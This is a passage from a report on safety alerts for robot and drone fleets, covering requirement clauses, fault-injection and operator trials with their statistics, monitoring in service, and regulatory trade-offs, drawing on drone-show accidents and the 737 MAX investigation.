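7. The system shall automatically record every condition, alert, acknowledgement, command and robot response on a common clock. The operating company shall report every missed or late safety-critical alert to the supplier and the responsible authority within ten days, even if nobody was hurt.
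   Reason: near misses can reveal a broken alert channel before an accident does.

Suppliers can meet clauses 1, 2, 3 and 5 through design, although the operating company has to provide the second person. Clauses 4 and 6 depend mainly on the company's staffing and training, and clause 7 depends on these as well as on design.

Purchasers are probably more likely to forget the group alert clause than any other. Only five of the requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected concern coordination among several robots or people.

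Clauses 4, 5 and 7 have older precedents. In *Human-Computer Interaction for Alert Warning and Attention Allocation Systems of the Multi-Modal Watchstation*, Obermayer and Nugent advised designers of a US Navy control station to send operators only the messages they need, raise a message's urgency if the operator delays too long, and keep a searchable log. They based this advice on a review of research and their own judgement, and their example designs had not been extensively tested.

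Under clause 6, companies should check people as they already check machines. According to the ATSB, the Melbourne company's manual required a test flight and a maintenance log entry after each update of the drones' onboard software. The company had no comparable check of its pilots after a control station update.

The same investigation supports automatic recording. Much of what is known about the screen that evening comes from a recording the pilot started 50 minutes before launch, and investigators would have had far less to work with if the crew had forgotten to start it.

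### Tracing each hazard to an alert

The easiest test is for the team to fill in a table with one row per hazard. Each row lists the condition, the detector, the message code, the rule that turns the code into an alert, the text on the screen, the operator's action and the test that covers it. Any empty cell is a gap. For Melbourne, the row for strong wind would have had a limit, a measurement and a readout, but no alert.

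The team should then trace each alert back to a hazard. If an alert has no hazard, the team can move it to a status display or the log. Tracing can't find a hazard that nobody listed, and it shows only that somebody planned an alert, not that the alert works.

### Injecting faults

Testers check whether the alert works by causing faults on purpose, first in one robot and then across the fleet. If a real fault would be dangerous, they can use simulated robots or real ones with their motors disabled.

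| Fault | In one robot | Across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance | Alter a carrier's brake data so that it needs 1.4 m to stop: one alert with the correct values | Simulate a wind of 10 m/s for 500 drones: one alert for the swarm |
| Lost link | Shield a carrier's antenna: its status becomes "unknown" and an alert appears | Switch off a hall's Wi-Fi access point: one alert names it, and all 60 carriers become "unknown" |
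| Frozen software | Stop a carrier's navigation program but leave its network software running: an alert still appears | Freeze the control station: the carriers stop, and an alarm that does not depend on that computer sounds |
| Old data | Set a carrier's clock ten minutes fast: the screen still shows the correct age of its data | Delay all messages by 30 seconds: the station greys out the old values |
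| Wrong setup | Withhold one drone's flight path: an alert appears before launch | Turn the whole show by 7 degrees: an alert appears before launch |

The last row is based on errors in the Orlando accident. Testers should also restore the links after each test and check that old reports don't delay new ones.

Faults can also occur together. With 20 kinds of fault there are 190 pairs, too many for most teams to test. They could start with pairs in which one fault might hide the other, such as a fire in a carrier while its hall has no Wi-Fi.

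Testers should inject each fault as close to its source as they safely can. If they type "brakes worn" into the fleet control software, they skip the detector, the radio link and any other alerts that real brake trouble would set off. The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX had this problem. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle to the airflow. Pilots in a simulator responded to the resulting movement of the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, but Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause it.

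The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* reports that on the real flights, the faulty sensor data also made the control column shake as a stall warning and set off alerts about conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. It compares three flights, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On all three, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. On the flight that landed, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain cut off the automatic trim.

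The tests also need long periods without injected faults, to measure false alarms. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of one a day, the chance of three days without any is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. Three days without a false alarm therefore give 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than one a day under the test conditions.

### Trials with operators

Injecting faults tests whether an alert reaches the screen, but not whether people respond to it correctly. Their response can depend on whether they expect the alert. In one simulator experiment, all 18 Boeing 747 pilots responded correctly to emergencies that matched those they had practised in training. Other research suggests that skills practised this way transfer well to similar tests but may fail in a real emergency, which is usually unexpected. According to a study for EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency,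 startled or surprised pilots may abandon a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind.

A company that announces "wheel slip drill at 10:00" therefore learns little about how its operators would handle wheel slip at 3:00. At least some participants should not know which fault will come, or when. All participants should be people who do the job or will do it, and they should be tested at the end of a normal shift as well as the beginning. *A Non-Intrusive Alert System for Maritime Anomalies* (Matthews, Bruyn Martin and colleagues, 2009) reviews research for Canadian navy operators who watch coastal shipping. It recommends testing alerts in conditions that represent the operators' real work, including the likely number of alerts.

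Testers should also check how the alert affects the work it interrupts. Obermayer and Nugent warn that people returning to a checklist may repeat a step or skip one they wrongly think they have done.

### What 59 successes prove

Suppose 59 operators each oversee 200 simulated carriers for two hours, with the usual requests. At an unannounced time, ten carriers in the north hall begin to slip. An operator succeeds by closing the north hall within 20 seconds of the alert, and all 59 do so.

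If the true success rate were only 95 percent, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

With any lower success rate, the chance of no failures would be even smaller. The trial therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is at least 95 percent. It takes 59 people because with 58 the chance would be 5.1 percent, just over the 5 percent limit. Showing a rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence would take 299 people without a failure.

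"95 percent confidence" describes the test, which passes a system with a success rate below 95 percent less than one time in 20. The test is also hard on good systems. If the true rate is 99 percent, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one of the 59 people fails. A larger trial can allow a few failures and still support the same conclusion:

| People tested | Failures allowed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 99% passes |
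|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

The testers have to choose a row before they start. If they test 59 people, see one failure and then add 34 more, they give a bad system two chances to pass.

The conclusion applies only to people like those tested, with that alert and that workload, so it doesn't cover worn brakes, or wheel slip during an alarm flood. If 30 of the 59 knew which fault was coming, only 29 were surprised, and 29 successes show a rate of only about 90 percent for surprised operators. A company also can't test six operators ten times each and count 60 results, because results from the same person are similar and an operator won't be surprised each time the same fault is repeated.

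The trial also assumes that the alert appears. If the detector finds 95 percent of real faults and operators respond correctly to 95 percent of alerts, the channel handles only about 90 percent of faults (0.95 × 0.95). Even a 95 percent success rate may not be good enough, since a fleet that relies on the operator in 50 dangerous conditions a year could still have two or three failures in that time.

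Few companies have 59 operators available to test. If a drone show company has six pilots and all six succeed, it has shown a success rate of only about 61 percent. It makes more sense for the manufacturer to run the large trial with pilots from many customers, and for each company to check that its own pilots know the alerts.

### Watching the system in service

After launch, the operating company should track how often each kind of alert appears, how many are false, how long operators take to act and how often they acknowledge an alert without acting. It should take a sudden drop in alerts as seriously as a rise, because an update may have broken the alert channel.

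Missed events are harder to count, since the alert log doesn't contain them. The company has to compare the log with independent records such as flight data, repairs, camera footage and complaints. It can also search the stored measurements for every time a value exceeded its limit and check whether an alert followed. If a mechanic replaces worn brakes on five carriers and only three had raised an alert, the other two are worth investigating.

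Real events accumulate slowly. A fleet that encounters 50 dangerous conditions a year needs more than a year to collect 59, and the software will probably change in the meantime. Companies that use the same control station could pool their results. The tests that cover an alert should be repeated whenever that alert changes.

### Detailed rules or performance targets?

A regulator could write numbers into the law, such as a 6-second limit for a wind alert, or require a result and let each manufacturer decide how to achieve it. With numerical limits, manufacturers know what to build, inspectors can easily check compliance with a stopwatch, and no company can gain an advantage by setting itself a lenient limit.

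The best argument for performance targets is that the right number depends on the robots and the hazard. Detailed rules can also forbid something useful. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2025), Pilot Institute, a US company that trains drone pilots, objected that the FAA's proposed Part 108 would require simplified controls that prevent pilots from flying manually when satellite positioning fails. Crowell & Moring nevertheless describe the proposal as performance-based overall.

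The value of a performance target depends on what regulators accept as evidence that it has been met. US rules for large aircraft require alerts that crews can easily detect and understand, even when several appear together. But the NTSB found that the FAA's guidance on how pilots respond to flight control failures did not adequately account for multiple alerts. It called for more robust methods of checking assumptions about pilots' responses.

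A sensible compromise is for the law to let manufacturers set the response times but prescribe how they must prove them. It could require a written response time budget for each hazard, fleet-wide fault injection, and a trial with operators who aren't expecting the alert. An inspector could check all three without knowing how many seconds a new kind of robot needs.

### The burden on small companies

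Pilot Institute argued that the proposed Part 108 would make companies create and send large amounts of data, some of it redundant, and that the cost would grow with a company's activity rather than its risk. Large companies can spread this cost more easily. According to Autonomy Global's *Grounded or Cleared for Takeoff?*, small drone businesses also feared that requirements manageable for a large company would be disproportionately hard for them.

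But a falling drone is just as dangerous if it belongs to a small company. Pilot Institute itself wanted stricter rules for personnel. It pointed out that US aircraft dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training, while the proposal had no standard test for the flight coordinators who would oversee drones. Pilot Institute sells drone training, so it could benefit from such a test, but the gap it described is real.

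The burden on a small company depends heavily on how the work is divided. If the manufacturer tests the alerts once for all its customers and the system keeps the log automatically, the company mainly has to train its operators and report failures. The number of reports of missed or late alerts under clause 7 grows with the number of failures, not the number of flights. Pilot Institute preferred the Canadian arrangement, in which companies report incidents to the manufacturer and the manufacturer sends the regulator a yearly summary. This saves work, but a year is too long for the regulator to wait to learn of a missing wind alert, so companies should report urgent failures to both the manufacturer and the regulator immediately.

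### Could mandatory alerts make things worse?

Regulators may require a new alert after every accident and never remove an old one. Suppose a law requires 20 kinds of alert on each of 200 carriers, and each kind produces one false alarm per carrier every 1,000 hours. An operator overseeing all 200 carriers would get 20 × 200 ÷ 1,000 = 4 false alarms an hour, even though each alert seems reliable by itself. Obermayer and Nugent's list of problems with existing systems begins with "too many alerts" and also includes startling sounds, false alarms and errors caused by interruptions.

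The ATSB's argument that busy pilots need active alerts is still hard to dismiss. The two concerns are compatible if the law requires alerts for hazards rather than for every error on every robot. The seven navy experts who reviewed Matthews and colleagues' designs wanted high-priority alerts to be more intrusive than low-priority ones. Clause 4 also limits the total load, so a supplier that adds an alert may have to group, demote or remove another.

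### Who answers for a lost alert?

Suppose carrier 117 correctly reports a brake error, but another company's fleet software drops the message because it doesn't recognize the code. The carrier's manufacturer can argue that it followed the message standard, which allows new codes. The software company can argue that nobody can write a rule for a code they have never seen. The warehouse can argue that it bought two products that each met the standard and had no way to test every message between them.

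All three are partly right, so the contract should name one company that answers for the whole alert channel, usually the one that combines the robots and the software into a working system. Before the system goes live, that company should make each type of robot send every code it can produce, and should check what appears on the screen. The manufacturer should announce new codes before releasing them, and the software should raise an alert for any serious code it does not recognise.

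US drone rules may eventually cover part of this gap. According to *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the drone industry association AUVSI, the FAA's proposal includes a Part 146 for certifying companies that provide automated data services to drones. The FAA could then hold these companies directly accountable, but Part 146 would not help a warehouse.

### Recommendations or binding rules?

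Accident investigators can usually only recommend changes. The NTSB told a US Senate committee that it neither issues operating standards nor certifies equipment. But investigators can propose a precise remedy without waiting for legislation, and companies may speak more openly to a body that can't punish them. Recommendations can also work, as one eventually did with Damoda's wind alert.

But a recommendation to one manufacturer does not bind its competitors, whose control stations may have the same gap. Two Australian agencies disagreed about whether guidance was enough to protect helicopter pilots who fly by sight and end up in cloud. According to ATSB's *Civil Aviation Safety Regulations Part 133 requirements*, the aviation regulator CASA asked the ATSB to withdraw the safety issue it had raised and proposed more guidance instead. The ATSB replied that it had repeatedly found protective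 measures that the helicopter company could have used but that were not mandatory for its daytime pilots.

Binding rules let a regulator impose penalties, but penalising a pilot does not add a missing check to the software. In 2025, the FAA took action against the licences of eight remote pilots, including the pilot suspended over the Orlando show.

Regulators may be able to require alerts for drone shows without a new law. CASA's permission for the Melbourne company already set a maximum height and a minimum distance from spectators, and CASA could presumably make a working wind alert a condition too. The company would then have a strong reason to demand the alert from its manufacturer. Such a condition works best if the control station enforces it. The Melbourne pilot knowingly raised the show to 126 metres, above the 120-metre limit, and the software still launched it.
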